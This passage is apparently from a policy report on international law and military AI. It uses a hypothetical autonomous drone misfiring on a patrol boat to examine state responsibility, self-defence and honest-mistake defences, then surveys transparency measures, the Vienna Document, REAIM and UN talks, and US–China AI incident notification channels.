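States might also let software respond on its own, especially to cyberattacks, which can happen too fast for people to follow. Deeks and colleagues warn that if both sides do this, they may be in an armed conflict before either government knows it. They suggest that, until a person can assess the situation, an automatic response should do only the minimum needed to stop the attack. Roscini adds that a person must be able to halt the response once the Security Council has taken effective measures, because the right of self-defence ends at that point.

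### A drone fires on a patrol boat

A hypothetical case shows how the rules fit together. State A keeps armed, uncrewed vessels in international waters near its rival, State B. The vessels are autonomous weapon systems, meaning that once activated they select and engage targets without further human intervention. A has programmed them to fire on any craft they classify as about to attack. One night a patrol boat from B swerves to avoid a fishing net and speeds up. One of A's vessels classifies the manoeuvre as an attack run and, without an order from anyone in A, fires a missile that disables the boat and kills three sailors.

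**Is A responsible for what the drone did?** A is almost certainly responsible, because a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces, even when they exceed their orders. Deeks and colleagues apply the same rule to algorithms. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) traces the state's responsibility through the commander who authorises the weapon's deployment. For systems that can change their own operating rules, it proposes treating the machine much like an organ of the state. *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain* (Yang, 2025) notes that lawyers have not settled whether an uncrewed vessel counts as a "ship" or a "warship". Either way, A's navy operates the drone. A would have a better argument against responsibility if a third state had hacked the drone, although B could answer that A should have secured it.

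B also has to find out whose drone it was, which can be slow. Deeks and colleagues mention that South Korea took weeks to blame North Korea for sinking one of its warships.

**Did A use force if it did not mean to?** Article 2(4) does not mention intent, and lawyers disagree about whether a pure accident counts as a use of force. If a missile had slipped off its launcher during maintenance, A could plausibly argue that it had not used force against B. Here A meant its drones to fire on craft they classified as hostile, and this one did. The mistake was about the target, so the better view is that A used force. B may doubt that there was a mistake. Deeks and colleagues point out that an aggressor could hide its intent in the code, and that opaque software makes it harder for the victim to tell an attack from a malfunction.

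**Was it an armed attack?** This question matters most for the risk of war, because only an armed attack gives B the right of self-defence under Article 51. In the *Nicaragua* judgment, the ICJ distinguished the gravest uses of force from lesser ones and held that an armed attack differs from a "mere frontier incident" in its scale and effects. A disabled boat and three deaths could count as either. In *Oil Platforms*, the court did not rule out that the mining of a single warship could be an armed attack. But it gave weight to the lack of proof that whoever laid the mine that hit the US-flagged tanker *Bridgeton* had intended to harm American vessels. A single error by a machine therefore looks more like a frontier incident, though B could reasonably argue that it was an armed attack.

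The United States doesn't distinguish between a "use of force" and an "armed attack." Under the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, which Roscini cites, any unlawful use of force permits a necessary and proportionate reply. This means a state doesn't have to put up with a string of small attacks. But it also removes a legal barrier to retaliation over small incidents, which AI is likely to cause, since most errors by individual drones will be small.

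The gap offers less protection if several errors happen close together. Roscini explains that when a state suffers a series of attacks, it may respond to them as a whole. Faulty software could produce such a series within hours. If A has installed the same update on 40 drones and three of them fire on B's boats in one night, B could reasonably believe that A has begun a campaign.

**What may B do?** While the drone is still firing, few people would deny the crew the right to sink it, although the legal basis is disputed if the incident falls short of an armed attack. Once the firing has stopped, B can attack A's other vessels only if it has good reason to expect another armed attack and no peaceful way to prevent it. Otherwise the attack would be an armed reprisal, which most lawyers consider unlawful. B can protest, demand an explanation and go to the Security Council. It can also take countermeasures,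 such as suspending some of its obligations to A under a trade agreement, but these must not involve force.

A can influence the answer. If it calls B within minutes, admits the error and orders its drones back to port, B will struggle to show that force is necessary. If A says nothing and the drones keep patrolling, B's case becomes much stronger. (A may also owe other ships a warning under the duty the ICJ recognised in *Corfu Channel* (1949).) If B overreacts and bombs A's naval base, A will probably gain a right of self-defence.

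If the shot was unlawful, A must make full reparation, which would include compensation for the boat and the sailors' families, and probably an apology. A must also end any continuing breach and, where the circumstances require it, give assurances that it will not happen again. A promise to be careful would do little to reassure B while dozens of identical drones are still at sea. To give a credible assurance, A would have to withdraw the fleet until engineers had found the fault, then show B enough of the results to convince it. A may find sharing the results harder than paying compensation, because they could reveal how to deceive its drones.

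### Honest mistakes

A will probably say that it made an honest mistake. International law has no settled answer to this defence. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that a state might not be responsible if it wrongly believed that it was under attack. Several other states, including the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Japan, seemed to agree. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without accepting legal liability.

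The international lawyer Marko Milanovic has tentatively concluded that the law might accept an honest and objectively reasonable mistake, but only for on-the-spot reactions in the conditions Webster described. The case for this is that people can act only on what they know at the time, and that a commander who would be condemned even for reasonable mistakes may hesitate during a real attack.

Opponents start from the text of Article 51, which requires an armed attack, not a belief in one. In *Oil Platforms* the ICJ called necessity a "strict and objective" requirement that left no room for discretion. RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) concerns the Ukrainian airliner that Iranian air defences shot down in January 2020 after mistaking it for a threat, killing all 176 people on board. The article proposes strict liability, under which a state is responsible for such an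 error however careful it was. Strict liability also makes the state that chose to run the risk bear the losses from errors, which gives it a reason to test its systems properly.

Milanovic's exception suits a frightened officer with seconds to decide, but it fits a drone badly because a drone has no beliefs that could be honest or dishonest. The people who chose its training data, set its firing threshold and sent it to sea had months to think. If the law keeps a reasonableness test, courts and governments should apply it to those earlier choices. They could ask whether A's legal review and testing were thorough, and whether A had tried to hack its own drone and tested it against other autonomous vessels. They could also ask why A needed a machine that fired without human approval, when losing it would have killed nobody.

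Leys expects autonomous weapons to push the law towards a more objective standard because nobody can question a machine about what it detected. States would then have a reason to make their weapons record more data. This won't work for every weapon, and Leys gives the example of Israel's Harpy, a drone that dives into enemy radars and explodes. If only the Harpy had detected the threat that justified the strike, the explosion would destroy the evidence.

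A might also plead *force majeure*, a defence available to a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event prevents it from meeting an obligation. *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict* (Albader, 2023) argues that the defence should never excuse breaches of humanitarian law by autonomous weapons. It looks just as weak here, because it is unavailable to a state that contributed to the situation or accepted the risk of it, and anyone who deploys an armed drone knows that it will sometimes misclassify what it detects.

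Accepting honest mistakes raises a further difficulty. A justification makes an act lawful, while an excuse leaves it unlawful but spares the actor some of the consequences. If A's mistake justified the shot, B's sailors might have had no right to fire back at a drone that was attacking them. Treating the mistake as an excuse avoids this absurd result. But someone then has to decide whether the excuse is good enough, and the legal scholar Vidmar observes that states have no central court with compulsory jurisdiction to do so. In practice B would judge A's excuse, probably while its leaders were still angry about the shot.

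A sensible compromise would be for A to compensate the victims whether or not its mistake was reasonable. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility are compatible with this, because they leave open whether a state with a valid defence must still pay for the damage. A could then pay quickly without admitting that it had broken the law, whereas the families of the *Vincennes* victims waited eight years for a settlement.

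### Is the existing law enough?

The United States, the United Kingdom and Russia have repeatedly called international humanitarian law sufficient to regulate autonomous weapons, according to Rosen (2024) in *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust*. Rosen considers this largely correct, since AI changes none of a state's obligations and the legality of a tool depends on how the state uses it. Yang finds no significant opposition to applying existing law to military AI. Carelessly worded new rules could do harm. Kgomosotho warns against adopting terms such as "unintended engagements" uncritically, because they may not match established legal standards. A state could use that phrase to make an unlawful strike sound like a technical fault.

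But existing law can apply to AI without doing much to prevent a war. It resolves most of the questions in the patrol-boat case, but only after the missile has hit. Even then, the ICJ can hear the dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and a judgment may take years. The court decided *Oil Platforms* 15 years after the last American attack. The threat of a future judgment may still deter a government that is deciding whether to retaliate, but it has much less influence on how a navy sets a drone's firing threshold.

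The law on the use of force also does little to limit the build-up of weapons that makes rivals afraid. In the *Nicaragua* case, the United States complained about Nicaragua's growing armed forces. The ICJ said that international law does not limit a state's armaments unless the state has accepted a limit, by treaty or otherwise. So A may build as many autonomous vessels as it likes, and B's fear of them does not make them unlawful. The talks on an autonomous weapons treaty are one attempt to get states to accept a limit.

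Fewer of the rules cover decision-support systems, which analyse, predict or recommend while a person formally decides. Suppose A had sent a crewed ship instead of a drone, and the captain had fired because software on the bridge wrongly labelled the patrol boat hostile. The law on the use of force would apply to the shot in the same way. But the treaty duty to review new weapons covers "weapons, means or methods of warfare", and Rosen notes that decision-support systems would not necessarily fall within it. The software might therefore have been used without any legal review.

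Diplomats discussing military AI have mostly overlooked how it could affect the decision to start a war. Leys found that the papers the United States, Russia and China submitted to the UN talks on autonomous weapons did not address how such weapons affect the law on the use of force, although China's warned that the weapons would make wars easier to start. *Computer says, "war"?* finds the same omission in the 2023 US-led political declaration on military AI, which concentrates on international humanitarian law. Rosen adds that the declaration covers only military organisations, so an intelligence agency outside the armed forces could use AI to pick targets without being subject to it.

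This has begun to change. *Computer says, “war”?* cites the 2024 Blueprint for Action, which mentions the UN Charter and the risks of miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. It also cites a June 2025 report by the UN Secretary-General on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. Rosen expects more from policy guidance and political commitments of this kind than from new law. One reason is that many systems can switch AI on and off, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a weapon was using it when it fired, although political commitments face the same problem.

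## Transparency between states about military AI

In the patrol-boat case, no rule requires State A to tell State B how its drones decide when to fire. B has to guess, and a cautious government will guess pessimistically. Garcia argues in *AI in military decision-making* that states guard their military AI so closely that others can't assess their intentions, which "fuels worst-case assumptions". If A told B more, B might lower p, the probability it assigns to an attack in the earlier calculation. The CSIS wargame gives this idea some support, although its result may have been due to chance.

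### When a disclosure is believable

A disclosure lowers p only if a peaceful state is more likely to make it than a state planning an attack. Suppose B puts the probability of an attack at 0.4 and would strike first at anything above 0.3. If A announces that it uses AI responsibly, B learns nothing, because an aggressor would say the same. Now suppose A publishes detailed rules for its drones and lets B's officers question the people who apply them. B thinks a peaceful state would do this 80% of the time and an aggressor 40% of the time, because an aggressor has more to hide. The odds of an attack then halve from 2:3 to 1:3, and p falls to 0.25, below B's threshold.

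B can also learn from a refusal to disclose. On the same assumptions, a peaceful state refuses 20% of the time and an aggressor 60%, so a refusal triples the odds that the state is an aggressor and raises p to 0.67. This gives states a reason to join in once disclosure is normal. But a state with honest reasons for secrecy could frighten its rival by staying silent, so a scheme should cover only what a peaceful state can safely reveal.

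Regular disclosure works slowly, by affecting what state B already believes about state A when a crisis begins. B needs incident alerts to learn what A's drones are doing tonight, because a report from last December can't cover that.

### Five things a state could disclose

A state risks least by disclosing its doctrine on human control, the rules for which decisions a person must make and which a machine may make alone. Knowing these rules helps a rival interpret what the machine does. A state can easily publish a false doctrine, but it must then keep its real rules secret while training thousands of people to follow them. The main drawback of honest disclosure is that a rival who knows a drone needs human approval for every shot also knows that jamming its radio link will stop it from firing.

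Most published doctrine is too vague to help. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* finds that the United States, the United Kingdom and India have adopted similar principles for military AI, such as reliability and traceability, but predicts that they will apply them quite differently. China had not formalised any. B cannot learn from a promise of "reliability" whether a drone will fire on a boat that swerves. Exaggerating human control can even be dangerous. If A has declared that a person approves every shot, B will assume that somebody ordered the missile that hit its boat, even if the system fired without an order.

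Approval procedures specify who must approve a system before a force uses it, who may switch it to a more autonomous mode, and which software changes require a new review. They are harder to fake than doctrine, because a real procedure leaves evidence in job titles, budgets, contracts and reports to legislatures. The Pentagon published such a procedure in its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, which it updated in 2023. Disclosing these procedures does little harm, though a rival may learn how slowly the force can field an upgrade or how little checking it does.

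A state can disclose its testing methods or its results. From the methods, a rival can learn whether anyone has tried the drone in heavy seas, among fishing boats or against another side's drones. It would learn more from the results, but they would also reveal the conditions in which the drone fails, such as fog, and an enemy could wait for them. Results are also easy to invent, since outsiders can't rerun the tests. Even when the results are honest, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) points out that simulations and trials give only a partial picture of how an AI system performs and fails.

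Incident records could matter most after an accident. Suppose state B believes that state A would order a limited attack about once in ten years, and that A's drones fire by mistake equally rarely. When a drone fires, B will think there is an even chance that A meant it. If A's records show two mistaken firings a year, the chance that this one was deliberate falls to about 5%. A state could exploit this by adding false incidents to its records before an attack. It could also leave out embarrassing incidents, although rivals will have seen some of them. Honest records have drawbacks for the state that shares them, because they expose faults and lead to demands to withdraw the fleet.

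Numbers and locations bear most directly on the military threat. Satellites and spies can check a count of large vessels fairly well, but they can't see whether a vessel is running software that lets it fire on its own, and an update could change that overnight. Precise locations are the most dangerous thing to reveal because they make the systems easier to destroy, which raises L, the discloser's loss if it waits and is attacked. Disclosing only regional totals would avoid most of that danger.

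States would do best to start by disclosing their approval procedures and testing methods for military AI. A rival would learn more from these than from a statement of principles, and disclosing them would reveal much less than disclosing test scores or coordinates.

### What happened to the Vienna Document

The best precedent for a regular exchange is the Vienna Document, which the states of what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011. Although the commitment is political, it requires the 57 participating states, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States, to send one another data on their land and air forces in Europe and Central Asia by 15 December each year. The data cover units down to the level of brigades and regiments, and include each unit's place in the chain of command, peacetime location, number of personnel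 and main weapons. States also exchange their defence plans and budgets, and give 42 days' notice of large exercises.

Other states can check the data. Each state must accept up to three inspections a year of areas where others want to look at military activity. It must also accept visits to the units it has listed, one a year for every 60 units, up to 15 a year. Visitors can therefore compare a brigade's tanks with the number reported, but software is much harder to inspect.

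The exchange gradually lost its value. States must invite observers to any exercise with 13,000 or more troops. For the Zapad exercise in 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700, while some Western governments put the real number several times higher. Russia also often used an exception for snap exercises, which need no advance notice if the troops themselves had none. In February 2014 it held one with about 150,000 troops while its forces were seizing Crimea. The states were supposed to update the document every five years, but Russia refused to negotiate a new version after 2011. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it stopped supplying its annual data.

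On 11 February 2022, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to demand an explanation for the Russian forces near its border. Russia did not give one within the required 48 hours, and it invaded on 24 February. Exchanging information cannot stop a government that has decided on war, but Russia's failure to answer a specific question it had agreed to answer was a warning. States cannot demand such explanations about military AI today, because no state has agreed to provide them.

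An exchange of information about military AI would be easier to evade. Russia had to split up exercises or misstate their size to stay below the troop threshold, and satellites could often detect this. A state could stay below a threshold for autonomy by describing its drones as remotely operated and leaving the autonomous mode switched off until a war began.

### What states have agreed about AI

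The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued the final text that November. It calls for rigorous testing, operator training, and safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Endorsing states also agree to release appropriate information about how they carry it out, but each decides what is appropriate. According to the Belfer Center, 58 countries had endorsed the declaration by November 2024. China and Russia were not among them. The United States has since suspended its work on the declaration, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*.

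The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit produced a non-binding document. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (RSIS, 2026) traces how support for them has changed, and the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Foreign Ministry, 2026) lists the supporters for 2026.

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
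|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

Of the 85 states that attended the A Coruña summit, only 35 signed the declaration on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Transparency reduces fear only between states that fear each other, so which states are missing matters more than the total. The signatories include Pakistan but not India, Ukraine but not Russia (which the organisers did not invite), South Korea but not North Korea, and Armenia but not Azerbaijan. Greece and Türkiye are a rare pair of rivals that both signed.

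The REAIM (2026) text nevertheless has the most detailed list of transparency measures so far. It invites states to share their national policies, oversight arrangements, and methods for legal review and risk assessment, and suggests joint exercises and visits to facilities. But states are to do all this "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate", and the clauses on sharing information and on visits apply only where consistent with national security. The text also recommends that states keep domestic audit trails and have domestic mechanisms for reporting incidents, but it does not ask them to show the records to anyone else. RSIS notes that the text left out a proposal from the summits' own expert commission for a permanent dialogue, where states could have asked each other about what they had shared.

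The UN General Assembly has involved more states but asked less of them. In December 2024 it asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. Only 31 member states replied, compared with 73 for a similar request about autonomous weapons (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). In the resulting June 2025 report, the Secretary-General encouraged states to consider regional transparency and confidence-building measures. The Vienna Document was also a regional agreement, among states with specific reasons to fear one another.

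On 1 December 2025, the Assembly adopted a second resolution, 80/58, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution but voted against this one, alongside Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States said the text risked leading to "a global governance regime". The wording published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, hardly justifies that fear. The Assembly decided to hold a three-day meeting and have UN staff write a factual summary of it. The rest of the resolution encourages states to work on the issue but does not oblige them to disclose anything.

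UN members met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 to discuss military AI, without the United States. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that participants discussed options ranging from information exchanges to a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure, and participants agreed only that more talks would be useful. Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026) describes the meeting as leaving more questions open than it resolved.

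According to Just Security, most states at the meeting wanted a new UN process, and many favoured a working group open to every country, perhaps focused on topics such as confidence-building measures. China supported a new process. Russia said it could accept a dialogue that worked by consensus and included all the major powers. It proposed the UN Disarmament Commission, where any state can block a decision. Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might make the United States and Russia more willing to take part. Such a rule would probably block a treaty that restricts weapons. It would do less harm to an information exchange, because states could agree on a short form and start using it while they argued about the rest.

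### What a mandatory declaration would contain

None of these texts requires a state to tell a rival anything specific about its military AI. A mandatory declaration would set the questions in advance, so that a state could not choose only the flattering ones. Rivals could adopt it by treaty or, like the Vienna Document, as a political commitment with fixed dates and a fixed format. Each December, a state would report:

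1. The decisions that a person must make before a weapon fires, any mode in which it can fire without approval, and the rank of the officer who can turn that mode on.
2. The offices that approve new systems and carry out legal reviews, and the kinds of software update that require a fresh review.
3. The conditions under which it tests weapons and decision-support systems, who runs the tests, and how often they repeat them, but not the scores.
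4. The number of times in the past year that a system engaged the wrong target or stopped obeying its operators, with the month and region of each incident.
5. The number of armed uncrewed systems in each broad class and region, and how many of them can fire without approval.
6. What has changed since the previous year, and an official who must answer written questions within 30 days.

A state with nothing to report under a heading would have to write "none", because a false "none" is a clearer breach than a blank. The right to ask questions may matter more than the form. B could ask whether the drones near its coast are among those that can fire on their own, then compare the answer with what its ships observe.

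The declaration would go to the other participating governments, not to the public. This would protect A against terrorists and uninvolved states, but not against B, which is both the main audience and the main threat. It would also do little for civilians. Human Rights Watch wants militaries to disclose AI's role in their use of force and its effects on civilians, and that information would have to be public.

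### Why states might lie or refuse

A state planning an attack would file a flawless declaration, so a government should never treat the form alone as proof of peaceful intent. But lying becomes harder as the answers become more specific. A state that falsely reports for five years that it has no autonomous mode has to keep that mode out of its exercises, its manuals and its contractors' job advertisements. One photograph or defector could then cast doubt on everything else it has reported. Declarations also help in the many cases where neither side wants war but each suspects the other. The Vienna Document was never likely to reassure Ukraine in 2022, but in a quieter year a nervous neighbour could learn through it that a column of tanks was on a routine exercise.

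Disclosure can also reveal weakness. If state A admits that its drones often misidentify small boats, state B may use small boats to exploit the flaw. States can remove much of this risk by leaving out test scores and technical causes, or by grouping incidents by region. The remaining risk is greatest for a weaker state that relies on bluffing about how good its systems are. Such a state may reasonably refuse to join unless it gets something in return, such as limits on its rival's deployments.

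A truthful declaration may also be alarming. B may have assumed that A's vessels need human approval, then read that 200 of them don't. Its p would rise, and the declaration would have made war more likely in the short term. Governments are sometimes too trusting, so the usual reply, that secrecy leads rivals to imagine something worse, doesn't always hold. A better reply is that B is safer finding out in December, when it can complain and negotiate, than in the middle of a crisis. Having to report the vessels might also lead A to keep a person in control of them.

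The hardest objection to transparency is that states gain from concealing some capabilities. A state that reveals a secret capability can use it to deter or pressure a rival, but the rival can then look for a countermeasure. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue that states are more willing to reveal a capability if the rival would struggle to counter it, or if they have other ways to achieve the same effect. Late in the Cold War, the United States showed the Soviet Union some of its ability to hunt missile submarines, but hid Canopy Wing, a programme for disrupting Soviet military communications.

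States have reason to conceal much of their military AI, because countermeasures can be easy. An enemy that knows which features a targeting system looks for can paint over them or build decoys. This is a good reason to leave technical details out of a declaration, but not to refuse to make one, since knowing who approves a launch does not help anyone hide from a sensor.

The reply fails for software that finds submarines and mobile missile launchers, which is among the AI that nuclear-armed states have most reason to fear. If A revealed how its software tracked B's submarines, B could change its patrols or quieten its boats, and more of its missiles would survive a surprise attack. A would lose some of its ability to destroy those missiles, so it will not disclose this information in an annual form. B would have to bargain for it, probably by offering to limit its own tracking systems.

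## Notification rules and crisis communication channels

If one of State A's drones fires on State B's patrol boat, a notification rule can get B an explanation within minutes, when an annual declaration would come too late. The explanation will calm B only if it reaches the people deciding how to respond and gives them some reason to believe it.

Drafters of a notification rule must decide which events trigger a notice, how soon it is due, what it must contain, who sends and receives it, whether either side must answer questions, and what protects the information in it. States have more than a century of experience with such rules, mostly for mines, ships and missiles.

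| Agreement | What triggers a notice | Deadline | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention VIII, 1907 | A state at war stops watching anchored mines it has laid | As soon as military needs permit | To shipowners, and to governments through diplomats |
| US–Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | An unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a nuclear war | Immediately | Mainly the hotline |
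| US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | A planned action that endangers ships or aircraft on the high seas | As a rule, three to five days ahead | Radio broadcasts to mariners |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | An accident whose radiation may harm another country | "Forthwith" | Directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| US–Soviet launch notification agreement, 1988 | The launch of a long-range land-based missile or a submarine-launched ballistic missile | At least 24 hours ahead | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in each capital |

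### What the older agreements settled

A good trigger for notification is an event that a duty officer can recognise without guessing at anyone's motives. The 1988 agreement uses a missile launch, which is hard to mistake for anything else. The 1971 agreement has a looser trigger, requiring notice only if the incident "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war", and it leaves that judgement to the side that has just lost control of a weapon.

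Notification rules with precise triggers can miss serious incidents. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which crashed in Pakistan. The two countries had agreed in 2005 to announce ballistic missile tests and in 2007 to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but neither agreement covered an unarmed cruise missile. Pakistan revealed the crash on 10 March, and India publicly admitted the mistake on 11 March. An agreement on military AI would have the same problem if it covered only certain types of weapon. It would do better to require notice of specified effects, such as a weapon firing without an order or software entering a network abroad.

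Hague Convention VIII suggests another trigger. It requires states that lay automatic contact mines, an early weapon that explodes without any human decision, to give a warning once the mines are no longer under surveillance. A modern version could require a notice whenever a navy loses contact with an armed drone. The convention's deadline is a poor model, because it lets a state wait until military needs permit a warning, and a state at war can nearly always say that they do not yet.

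The convention applies only in war, but the International Court of Justice recognised a peacetime duty in *Corfu Channel* (1949). In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The court inferred from Albania's close watch on the strait that the government must have known about the mines, and held that it should have warned approaching ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. It based this duty partly on "elementary considerations of humanity". Even if someone had laid the mines only the night before, too late for a general notice, Albanian lookouts had seen the warships almost two hours before the first explosion, which left time to warn them.

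A state that knows its drones are malfunctioning near a shipping lane would probably owe the same warning today, even without a treaty on AI. Whether the duty covers uncontrolled software in a foreign network is much less certain, because the court ruled on a deadly hazard in a state's own waters.

A fast notice is hard to make accurate, because in the first hour nobody knows exactly what went wrong. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident for more than two days, by which time Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. The convention that states adopted later in 1986 balances speed and accuracy by having a state first report the nature, time and place of an accident, then send the details as it learns them.

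A notice should contain information the receiver can check against its own observations. Under the 1988 agreement, a notice includes the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact, and stays valid for four days. A radar operator can compare a missile's track with all of these details. The notice does not include the purpose of the test, which the operator could not check.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up separate channels for leaders and specialists. They agreed on the hotline, a teletype link, in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when important messages had taken hours to arrive. Each government promised to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement left most naval incidents to the navies, which exchanged information through their attachés and met every year to review what had happened. An admiral could therefore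 raise a near-collision without turning it into a dispute between national leaders. AI incidents need both kinds of channel, because most will be minor but a few may be serious.

Most of these agreements have few rules on replies. The 1971 agreement lets either side ask about an unexplained nuclear incident but does not oblige the other to answer. The stronger 1986 convention requires a state that reports an accident to respond promptly to questions from affected countries, as far as is reasonably practicable. It also lets the sender mark details as confidential. An AI agreement would also need to state that a notice is not an admission of legal responsibility. Otherwise, a government's lawyers may delay a notice for hours while they argue over the wording.

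### Messages that nobody passed on or answered

The hotline proved useful within four years. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship USS *Liberty* by mistake. President Johnson used the link to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that aircraft from a US carrier were on their way only to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt. Nobody can know how Soviet leaders would have interpreted the flight without the message, but it was a good message because it was early and specific, and Soviet forces could watch whether the aircraft did what Johnson had said.

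A notice can also fail even when it arrives early. In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had informed Russia's foreign ministry weeks earlier, but nobody passed the notice on to the radar crews. They saw a track that resembled a missile from an American submarine, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The rocket fell into the sea near Spitsbergen. Experts still dispute how close Russia came to a launch. The remedy is to test the whole route from the ministry to the radar station, for example by sending a practice notice at night and timing how long the officer at the screen takes to confirm it.

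Crisis communication with China has failed in a different way. After a US reconnaissance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, killing the Chinese pilot, the US embassy spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials, who did not take its calls. By February 2023 the two militaries had a dedicated line, but China declined a call between the defence ministers after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. According to Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Chinese officials do not want to talk to Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days.

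If Freeman is right, neither better equipment nor a duty to give a full reply will help, but a smaller duty might. Both governments could authorise a duty officer in advance to send one of a few fixed answers, such as "received" or "we are checking", without waiting for a decision from the leadership. Some Chinese analysts object more fundamentally that crisis lines make patrols close to China safer for US forces and so encourage more of them. This objection is somewhat persuasive for ships and aircraft, which the United States sends there on purpose, but less so for an AI system that went somewhere its operators never intended.

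### The dialogue and channel of September 2026

The United States and China have agreed in principle on a channel for AI incidents. *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and said on 20 September 2026 that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

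Xi Jinping then paid a state visit to Washington, after which each government published its own text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's version, in which the two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by November 2026", and agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Super intelligence is President Trump's preferred name for AI. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, refers to an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", and places the next exchange "in November 2026".

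The wording could later affect which accidents require notice. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not contain it. After an embarrassing accident with a simple drone, an American official could argue that no notice was due because the drone's software was not super intelligence.

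Neither text creates a legal obligation. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the arrangement has no enforcement or verification and does not restrain either side's AI, and therefore judges it as a confidence-building measure, not as arms control. That standard seems fair because, if the calls go through, such an arrangement can succeed without limiting any weapons.

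In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let either nation promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither topic appears in the Chinese text. Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, report that Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the dialogue, seven weeks after the White House had described it as established.

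It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Bessent said a week before the leaders' meeting that it would advance the dialogue, and Trump and Xi did discuss AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Either government could count that as the exchange. But the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor the incident channel. It says Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement in its headline, but an aggregator's headline is weak evidence, and Xinhua's account mentions no such agreement. On the same day, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global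 regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

Almost every part of the notification rule is still missing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements do not say who would staff the channel, which incidents count, or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent's word "promptly" is the closest thing to a deadline. It is also unclear whose models a country must report on. Chinese companies publish models that anyone can download. If a criminal in a third country used one to attack an American hospital, Beijing might not know about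 the attack and would be unlikely to call the model its own.

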